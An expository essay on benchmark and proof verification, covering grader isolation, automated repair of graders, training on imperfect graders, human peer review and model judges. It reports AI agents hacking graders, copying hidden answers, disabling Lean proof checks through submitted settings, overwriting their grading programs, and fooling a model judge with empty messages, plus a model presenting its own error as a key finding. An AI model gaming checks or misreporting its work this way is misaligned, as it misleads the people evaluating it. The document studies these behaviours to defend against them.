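The grader needs its own copy of the specification, such as the tests or the theorem statement, where the producer cannot reach it. Otherwise the producer can pass by changing the task. Peano Lab and comparator do this for proofs by keeping the original statement. Zeng and colleagues do it for agents by grading in a separate sandbox. They told Claude Opus 5 about publicly known exploits and had it attack graders that an automated process had repaired. The model succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when the grader had a separate sandbox and in 82.0% when the grader shared the agent's sandbox.

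The submission should enter the sandbox as inert data, and the grader should rebuild everything else from clean copies. Files from the agent's workspace can alter the result if they can run alongside the grader. An exported Lean proof is inert because it contains nothing that can run. A submitted program cannot be fully inert, since the grader has to run it to test it, but the grader can measure and compare results in a separate process. Zeng and colleagues moved the grading for KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs, into a separate sandbox and its timing into a separate process. Before any further repairs, the success rate of attacks fell from 85.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 93.1% to 3.1% for Opus 5.

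Answers and hidden tests must stay out of the agent's reach, or a high score may only show that it can copy. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that had copied the human fix for about a quarter of its correct answers. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied hacked runs from three benchmarks and found that most leaked answers were files on the agent's own machine. Hiding the grader's files until grading began would have stopped most of these leaks, whereas blocking internet access would have stopped very few. But Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* says that the most common loophole on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was finding solutions online.

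An automated check can give a different verdict on the same work if the check or the software it depends on changes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, note that a benchmark's environment drifts after release as the outside software it depends on changes. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, though it hardly changed the ranking. A score therefore needs to come with the exact version of the tasks, the grader and the software they use. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers. When the first number changes, users need to run the agents again. When the second changes, they need to regrade the agents' saved work, and when only the third changes, the old scores still stand.

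Developers should test a grader on known good and known bad submissions before using it. Otherwise, a benchmark may look hard only because its grader rejects everything, or easy only because it accepts everything. The bad submissions should include some that crash or time out, in case the grader treats an error as a pass. Asking a model whether the grader works is a poor substitute for this testing. Rajan had an AI judge predict whether newly written tests would block particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. Of the judge's 61 "yes" predictions that running the tests could confirm or refute, 30 were wrong. The judge also counted seven weak tasks as repaired, when only one was.

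Known-good work also helps interpret a successful attack. When Rajan withheld the human fix from the attacking model, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the correct fix. Counting every pass as an exploit would have made the tests look worse than they were.

Wang and colleagues turn much of this into a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers. The checklist ends with trial attacks on the benchmark before release. They also built an AI auditor, BenchJack, and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

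Other people should be able to rerun the grader on the same submission, which can expose a misreported score or a faulty installation. They also need a record of how the agent produced its work. Terminal-Bench requires a full record for every passing attempt on its 2.0 leaderboard. Attempts that involve reward hacking score zero, and the organisers remove submissions that cheat.

### Full marks from an isolated grader

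Zheng and colleagues describe two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 in which the grader was isolated from the agent but still wrongly gave full marks. In one run, the task was to prove a theorem in Lean. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch, as it should, but the submitted files contained a setting that turned off the proof check the grader relied on. The files came in through the task's normal submission route, and the grader applied their settings instead of treating them only as material to check.

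In the other task, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged to the same customer. It found the answers online and submitted them in the requested format. In a different run, an agent solved the same task honestly and also got full marks. Even a careful examination of the final file could not reliably tell an honest answer from a copied one.

Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that integrity belongs to the whole path from agent to score. They set out seven conditions:

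1. The agent cannot see protected information.
2. The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
4. The score comes from the grader's own output.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed results count as failures.
6. Nothing protected or left over from one run reaches the agent afterwards.
7. Passing the check means what the task's designers intended.

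They then worked out how much a separate environment for the grader would help on its own. For the first four conditions, it would have blocked the attacks in 82–95% of the vulnerable tasks, depending on the condition. It would have made no difference to the fifth and seventh, which depend on how the grader interprets its input rather than on who can access it. Separation is effective and takes little effort, but somebody still has to judge whether a pass shows what it is meant to show.

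Their software, BenchShield, checks for exposed routes before a run and records what happens during it, using evidence from outside the agent's control. They tested it on 144 runs, some honest and some deliberately hacked. It reached a verdict on 126 and was right about 96% of them. It never certified a hacked run as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest runs as hacked. A model given only the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

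The timing of exploits is another reason to watch the whole run. In the hacked runs studied, the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. A reviewer who inspects only the starting files and the final answer can easily miss the exploit.

### Automated repair

Fixing graders by hand is slow, and closing one loophole often leaves others. Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three AI agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the grader to block whatever worked, and a *solver* attempts the task honestly to check that it is still possible. If the solver fails, the system discards the change. The cycle repeats until the hacker stops finding exploits or the budget runs out.

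The hacker can read the grader's code, which lets a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find later. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Flash did the hacking and fixing, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with publicly reported exploits fell from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, its success rate fell from 39% to 17% without any hints, but only from 50% to 39% with known exploits. KernelBench was easier to protect because its tasks share one grader, so a single repair can cover them all.

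Zeng and colleagues added the separate sandbox and let the fixer narrow the list of files that pass into it. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair the graders for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested them against stronger models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts:

| | Original grader | Separate sandbox | Sandbox and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
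| Attacks that succeed without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeed with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs work well against an attacker that cannot see the grader and much less well against one that can. This matters for public benchmarks because publishing a grader lets others rerun it but also lets attackers study it. More rounds of repair helped, with diminishing returns. Attacks by a model that could read the grader succeeded 76.8% of the time after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

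A fixer could stop every attack by making the grader reject everything, so each repair has to pass three tests. A reviewer model rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter the task. The system then replays earlier honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the grader nor a reference solution attempts the task from scratch. Without these safeguards, the final pass rate for honest attempts was 71.2% instead of 91.2%. Attacks also succeeded slightly less often, so judging by the attack success rate alone would have favored the worse grader.

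The fresh attempt catches mistakes that the replays miss. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed. The solver failed, and the fixer put the file back. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same problem on KernelBench, where, to save money, they checked repairs only against a reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code, and the mistake went unnoticed because the reference solution did not load code that way.

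Wang and colleagues also extended BenchJack to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, it cut the share of tasks it could hack from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them it could no longer hack any. These results cover only the attacks BenchJack can find, so a better attacker might still succeed.

### Training on an imperfect grader

In reinforcement learning for reasoning and coding, a model attempts each problem several times, and the grader gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. The training algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the grader accepts a wrong answer, training can therefore teach the model to produce more answers like it.

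Random errors in the check do little harm in training. The model learns from the difference in average reward between right and wrong attempts. This difference is 1 with a perfect check, and s − f with a check that accepts right attempts at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, the difference is 0.75, so the model should learn more slowly but still in the right direction. It would learn nothing if the difference were zero, and would learn to give wrong answers if it were negative. A false acceptance rate that would ruin a filter can therefore be tolerable in training, as long as the model cannot predict which wrong answers will pass.

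Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on simple Python problems while randomly inverting the grader's results for all of a model's attempts at a problem. With 20% of the results inverted, the trained model's average score was within one percentage point of the score from training without inversions, and with 30% it was about two points lower. With only a few runs at each level, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. They also redrew the errors each time a problem came up, whereas a real test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time.

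Egashira and colleagues studied grading errors that a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models mostly kept reasoning properly and added the word, but their improvement stalled because almost every answer earned full marks. When the word was "python", the models began writing imitation code with made-up output, and their accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct grader.

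A grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much it harmed the models. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm. When a grader rejected everything written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

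These flaws were artificial. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined the natural gaps in a test suite that people use for training. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and the margin for a harmful effect before seeing the results. Two groups of runs used the same small coding model, the same 250 Python tasks and the same amount of compute. One group's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a separate set of about 105 per task.

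After 400 steps, the group trained on the weak tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems. The upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. Yet this group's training rewards were 8.37 points higher, so anyone watching only the rewards would have thought it was doing much better. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the larger test set, and judged about 48% truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or invalid inputs.

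The models do not seem to have learned to exploit gaps in the weak tests. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. This audit predicted which tasks would have the most wrong programs rewarded. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

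The result is reassuring only for short training runs on small models. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training improved them by less than three points in either group, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain. Larger models that train for longer have more chances to learn what a weak test accepts. Zhang also cites earlier work in which a model that learned reward hacking became misaligned more broadly.

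Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. In one study they cover, eight models could overwrite the program that graded them, but only two learned to. In another part of that study, six models first trained on examples of which just 1.2% contained hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

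They recommend measuring a grader's false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own output at both the start and the end of training, because error rates from a fixed set of examples may not hold once the model changes. The evidence so far is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. None of these studies examined training with graders for long agent tasks, where the model being graded has the most opportunity to interfere with the check.

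## Human reviewers

A test suite can show that a program returns the right median, but not that a paper's argument is convincing or that a report picks out the findings that matter. Someone has to read the work and form an opinion on those questions. When other people act on that opinion without reading the work themselves, they are relying on an attestation.

### What a reviewer does

A reviewer who approves a piece of work has usually read all of it, closely checked only parts of it, and compared the result with what they already know. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a referee checks 20 at random. If one step is wrong, the referee has a 10% chance of checking it. If ten are wrong, the chance of checking at least one of them is about 66%. Spot checks are therefore better at distinguishing careless work from careful work than at finding a single mistake.

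Experts can beat these odds because they know where to look. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, describes explaining his research problem to a famous mathematician, who saw within one conversation which extra hypotheses it needed. Friedman and his adviser had taken several months to work that out. He attributes the speed to intuition built up over many years, which helps the reviewer but can't be inspected by anyone else.

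Reviewers also have something to lose if they approve bad work. When referees are anonymous, the editor and the journal carry most of that risk. Friedman finds it odd that OpenAI named only "OpenAI" as the author of its October papers, which means no individual mathematician's reputation depends on them.

Journal referees check less than many readers assume. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thought most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. It also cites interviews in which editors of leading mathematics journals said they first get quick opinions on a paper's importance. Checking for correctness comes later, takes a long time and does not guarantee that the paper is correct. The American Mathematical Society's guidelines make authors, not journals, primarily responsible for correctness.

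Even so, the results often hold up. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). All of the errors, about two per paper, were minor and correctable. Mathematicians have relied on this theorem for decades, so its literature has probably had more scrutiny than most.

### Relying on other people's checks

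The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argues that if Ann has no evidence for a claim but has good reason to think that Bob does, she has good reason to believe it herself, even if she could not follow his evidence. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If knowledge required having all the evidence oneself, nobody would know what the paper reports. Hardwig concludes that people can know things through others, or else that the knowledge belongs to the group. He adds that it is sometimes more rational to defer than to think for oneself, because a layperson who insists on judging the evidence alone will often judge it badly.

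Mathematicians have the same problem, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig says that anyone relying on an expert must assume the expert is truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge. An honest expert who overestimates how well they checked something can mislead people as badly as a dishonest one.

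Ann still needs a way to judge Bob's competence if she doesn't share it. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) suggests several kinds of indirect evidence, including how well an expert answers critics, whether other experts agree, what the expert stands to gain, and how often the expert has been right before. Ann can use all of these without following the technical argument, though each can mislead her.

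### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument about mathematics in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, doubted it, simplified it, taught it and used it elsewhere. Publication only starts the process. They describe an American and a Japanese group who announced contradictory results in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, although at least one proof had to be wrong. The evidence favoured the Americans only when a third group's proof agreed with theirs.

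The three computer scientists used this account to argue against formally proving that programs are correct. They said such proofs are long and dull, so nobody would discuss, teach or reuse them, and the proofs would never get the scrutiny that makes a theorem believable.

Advocates of formal verification reply that a machine-checked proof does not need interested readers, because people can scrutinize the checker and the theorem statement instead. Thousands of proofs go through the same checker, so it gets used and attacked more than any one proof would. Fukui thinks the 1979 paper was right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about what people would end up scrutinizing.

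Reviewers also have much less to read. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, nearly 380 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to review. But the statements contained 218 custom definitions, which only an expert could judge. Four weeks after the release, people were still disputing whether one of the formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did.

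Two of the three returned to the subject after OpenAI's October release. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a flood of unreadable proofs wastes mathematicians' limited time. They also ask who checks the checker, citing the summer's Lean bugs. The question is fair, but they go too far in blaming the failure of the independent checker nanoda on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel. The Lean developers say the two programs had different bugs. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Their preprint is dated 18 November 2026, two days before the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

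Another of their examples casts as much doubt on human readers as on machines. Euler's formula says that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. Mathematicians accepted it around 1750, before anyone had carefully defined such solids. For a picture frame, V − E + F is 0, and for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 4. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before settling on a definition that excludes these cases.

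Their best argument, which Bastounis and colleagues also make, is that people learn techniques by reading a proof. This is a reason to want readable proofs, but not to doubt that the checked theorem is true.

### Is a Lean result also an appeal to authority?

Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks he will not *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He compares mathematics to a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the skeptic, but someone who only reads Lean's output has not taken part in the dialogue.

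He illustrates the difference with the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line that meets the circle in three soon becomes convinced that there isn't one and begins to see why, whereas a certificate from a proof checker would only convince them.

Friedman is right about nearly everyone who hears that a theorem "is checked in Lean", since few of them will run any tests. But a listener who doubts the authority can run the ones that Kevin Buzzard lists on the Xena Project blog and should get the same result as everyone else, whereas someone who doubts a referee can read the paper themselves or ask a second referee, who may disagree. By Friedman's standard, which is stricter than Hardwig's, few mathematicians would know most of the theorems they use.

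### Changing the name on the paper

Huber and colleagues tested whether reviewers' approval depends on the author's name as well as the work. They used an economics paper that Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize in 2002, wrote with Inoua. According to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, while Inoua, his former student, had 42. The team invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and varied which name they saw.

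The rejection rate was 48% when reviewers saw no author's name, 23% when they saw Smith's, and 65% when they saw Inoua's. The experiment used a single paper, so the size of the names' effect may well differ for other papers. The experiment also doesn't show which of the three groups judged the paper most accurately.

Readers can already see the author's name and want the reviewer to add information beyond it. If the reviewer rates a paper more highly because its author is famous, a reader who also gives weight to the name counts the fame twice. This happens even if a laureate's past work is evidence about the new paper, as one could argue in the reviewers' defense.

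Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran a larger test at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining (*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, 2017). Four people reviewed each of about 500 submissions. Two saw the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), and two did not (double-blind review). Both pairs read the same papers, so differences in quality between papers by famous and unknown authors cannot explain the result.

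Seeing authors' names multiplied reviewers' odds of recommending acceptance by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper had an even chance of a favourable review without names, its chance would rise to 62% with a famous author or 68% with a top company. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that the statistical method can produce false alarms under some plausible conditions, so the exact multipliers should be treated with some caution.

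Huber and colleagues call double-blind review a minimum requirement for an unbiased process. It keeps the author's name from influencing the decision, unless reviewers guess the name from the topic or find the paper online, but it doesn't address differences between reviewers.

### Changing the reviewer

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that hides authors' names from reviewers, has twice measured those differences. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, so even two committees choosing at random would have agreed on many rejections and disagreed about only roughly 35% of the papers. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

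The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that rerunning the whole process would replace about half of the accepted papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, looked at the papers again seven years later. Among the accepted papers, they found no relationship between reviewers' quality scores and later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at picking the strongest.

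Conference reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, and they have a limited number of places to fill. Two reviewers can agree that every result in a paper is correct and still disagree about accepting it. The NeurIPS experiments therefore show how much a decision depends on who makes it, but not how often reviewers miss mistakes.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues describe inserting nine major errors into each of several papers and sending them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, a miss rate of more than two thirds. A short training course helped only slightly. The reviews worked better than the miss rate suggests, because a reviewer needs to find only one fatal error to recommend rejection.

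### Ninety-nine per cent certain

Long proofs can exhaust even willing and expert referees. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After years of work, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with a caveat.

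The 99% figure expresses how confident the panel felt. Nobody could compare it with a track record, because no one had refereed a hundred similar proofs and counted the failures. Another mathematician also couldn't tell from the figure where the remaining doubt lay, and so couldn't continue the check from where the panel had stopped.

Hales had begun a formal proof in 2003, while the refereeing was stalled. His team finished it in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the original proof, and it showed that the referees had been right to be confident.

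Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes had a similar wait. He announced it in 2013 and then corrected some problems. The argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check was complete by 10 November 2026.

Short proofs fare much better under human review. El Louadi notes that when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians published a version the same day, having verified it themselves.

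### Forecasts and findings

Fukui, a psychiatrist who does mathematics in his spare time, submitted a paper of about sixty pages claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) The reviewer, who responded in 2026, did not look for an error. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden error and that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and suggested that Fukui formalise the proof in Lean with the help of AI.

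He found that one step had no proof. The manuscript relied on certain expressions never being perfect squares, but argued only that they were not squares as polynomials. This is not enough, because a polynomial such as t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, a perfect square.

Fukui calls the reviewer's opinion a forecast rather than a finding. The reviewer had estimated the share of such submissions that are correct (p in the earlier formula for the share of accepted work that is right) but had not tested this one. Someone who rejected every amateur solution to a famous problem without reading it would nearly always be right, but would also reject the rare solution that worked.

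A finding is different because other people can check it. A reviewer who says that a step fails can point to the step and explain why, as with t² + 1, so nobody needs to trust the reviewer. An approval can't normally be checked this way, because there is no failed step to point to. The most an approving reviewer can do is say which parts they read and how closely.

### The 940-page draft

On 20 November 2026, hours after the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis without using AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad had been looking closely at the draft for months and had given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". They had planned to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text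 before announcing it.

Few readers could judge the draft, so they relied on Vakil's word, and Vakil cited his "great faith" in Conrad's judgement. This is the situation Hardwig describes, with one more person to trust. Vakil was careful to call the proof "proposed" and asked people to check it quickly. But he was president of the American Mathematical Society, and the number theorist Persiflage (2026) objected in the post *Initial Thoughts on RH* that his announcement amounted to an implicit endorsement.

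According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the draft was 940 pages long, and Vakil added an update about eight hours after posting it. Several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. The next day, IANS (2026) reported that Vakil said the issues would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof.

The reports do not establish that AI beat an expert by several months. Conrad may have found and fixed many other problems in that time, and he had not said that the proof was complete. Many people were also examining the draft at once. Persiflage gave little weight to the AI analyses he received, because ChatGPT often raises serious-sounding objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. He doubted the proof anyway, partly because of second-hand accounts of Masullo's earlier claims, which he told readers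 to take with a massive grain of salt. His doubt is a prediction, while the reported problems are possible errors that number theorists can confirm or rule out by reading the passages concerned.

### Grading AI work by hand

People also review AI systems' work when no answer key or test suite can capture what makes it good. In October 2026, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and had people review the results.

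*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work on each task by the share of items it satisfies on a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it, and the missing items tended to be the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work.

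Reviewers found mistakes of judgement by reading the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader that checked only whether the code ran and the percentages added up would have missed the error.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard, which is what Epoch expects from its own staff. The index had ranked the models but had not shown that even the top two would fall short of this standard.

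The hand grading covered only eleven tasks, and other graders might weigh the items differently. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the finding that no model passed any task is partly a result of which tasks remained. Still, Epoch's staff act on their own verdicts, since they now partly automate the chart task in their daily work.

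### When approval carries weight

A reviewer needs competence in the specific thing they are reviewing. A number theorist may be able to judge a written proof but not the Lean version of its main theorem. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches for METR knew of project requirements that the tests did not cover.

*Access* means that a reviewer can see the work itself and, ideally, question whoever produced it. When Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz worked through it and kept sending him questions. One of them exposed a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. A reviewer who gets only a summary, or only the results a company chooses to show, cannot check the work this way.

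Katz also had time, and the importance of the theorem gave him a reason to use it. Most papers get much less attention, especially if people already trust the author. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. He thought the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail. An approval is therefore more informative if the reviewer says how long they spent and what they skipped.

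*Independence* from the author matters because friends, colleagues and employers have reasons to be generous. In 2021 Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, appeared in a journal that belonged to his institute and had him as chief editor. A special committee made the decision without him. Two outside experts, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, had already reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and most mathematicians have not accepted the proof. The committee may have judged it honestly, but outsiders had less reason to trust its approval than the approval of a journal with no connection to him.

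Reviewers should also be independent of each other, for the same reason that a second proof checker adds nothing if it has the same bugs as the first. Even reviewers who never speak to each other may overlook the same mistake because they had the same training.

The best evidence that a reviewer judges correctly is a record of being right, but few reviewers have one. Fukui cites work by the logician Benedikt Löwe showing that agreement between referees doesn't establish that they are right, since they may agree on a mistake. Waiting for corrections is not much better, because mathematicians seldom publish them. Journals could occasionally send reviewers a paper with known errors, as the *BMJ* did. Like running a grader on known bad submissions, this would show how reliable each reviewer's approval is.

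## AI models as reviewers

Few people have time to grade thousands of answers, so researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that acts as a grader or reviewer. Its verdict is still an attestation, even though the process is automatic.

Suppose a model judge approves a summary of a scientific paper. If anyone can download the model and run it with its randomness turned off, other people should get the same verdict. Matching verdicts confirm that the model produced the original one, but not that the summary is accurate. Repeating a multiplication gives better evidence that the answer is correct, because we can check each step separately against a rule of arithmetic. The main reason to believe a model judge is that it has been right about similar work before, which is also why we trust a human referee. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, might disagree.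 Many judges are also commercial products, and if the company changes or withdraws one, nobody can repeat its verdicts.

### From prompt to score

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as answering emails and ordering cabs. For each task, people wrote down reference actions a successful agent must take. Ordinary code can check that an agent replied to the right email, but the agent can word its reply in many ways, so a model judge compares the reply with the reference (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026).

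A program builds the *prompt* from the user's task, the reference reply and the agent's reply. It adds a *rubric* with instructions on what to check, such as the signature in an email. The model's *output* is a decision on whether the two replies are equivalent. The program then works out the *score*, passing the agent only if every required action has a match, in an allowed order and, where timing matters, at the right time. For *aggregation*, the researchers run each task three times and average the results into a pass rate.

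Other model judges differ mainly in what they output. Some give each piece of work a single score, for instance from 1 to 5. These scores are easy to average, but a judge may not use the scale consistently. A pairwise judge picks the better of two pieces of work, which avoids the scale but doesn't show whether either piece is good. A rubric can split quality into many small items that the judge marks separately. In a panel, several judges grade the same work, and the researchers take the average or the majority verdict.

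Models can write the rubrics too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an AI agent called Faraday that learned to replicate research papers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task, and another model used the rubrics to grade Faraday's work. Those grades served as the training rewards. Faraday's developers reported that, according to their rubric-based judge, it beat two leading models on 73% of machine learning tasks like those in its training and on 60% of tasks from other sciences. This comparison would not reveal whether training had taught Faraday to write whatever such a judge scores highly.

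### Comparing work with a reference

Froger and colleagues had people label 450 agent runs as successes or failures. They then compared their combined grader, which uses code wherever it can, with a model judge that got all the criteria and the agent's actions in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Share of accepted runs that were right | Share of right runs accepted |
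|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Code plus model judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |

When the model judged runs on its own, nearly half of those it accepted were failures. The same model was far more reliable when code handled the exact details and the model only compared short texts.

Froger and colleagues found that the combined grader still had a weakness when they used an early version to train an agent. In search tasks, the only action to grade was the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to write messages that passed the judge despite containing no meaningful information. Adding a general check on message style stopped this in later experiments. The researchers had also tested the grader by altering correct runs in ways that should or should not change the verdict, but they note that such tests catch only the problems somebody anticipated.

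This may also affect models that people use every day. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression rather than a measured result.

### Judging research proposals

Much work has no reference answer to compare it with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody knows for certain which is better, so the study used the opinions of experienced researchers as the reference.

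Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find weaknesses that existing security tests miss. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

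Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeller. The labels and scores agreed on 77% of pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The others scored within the margin of error of guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did less reasoning before answering. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because many pairs share a proposal.

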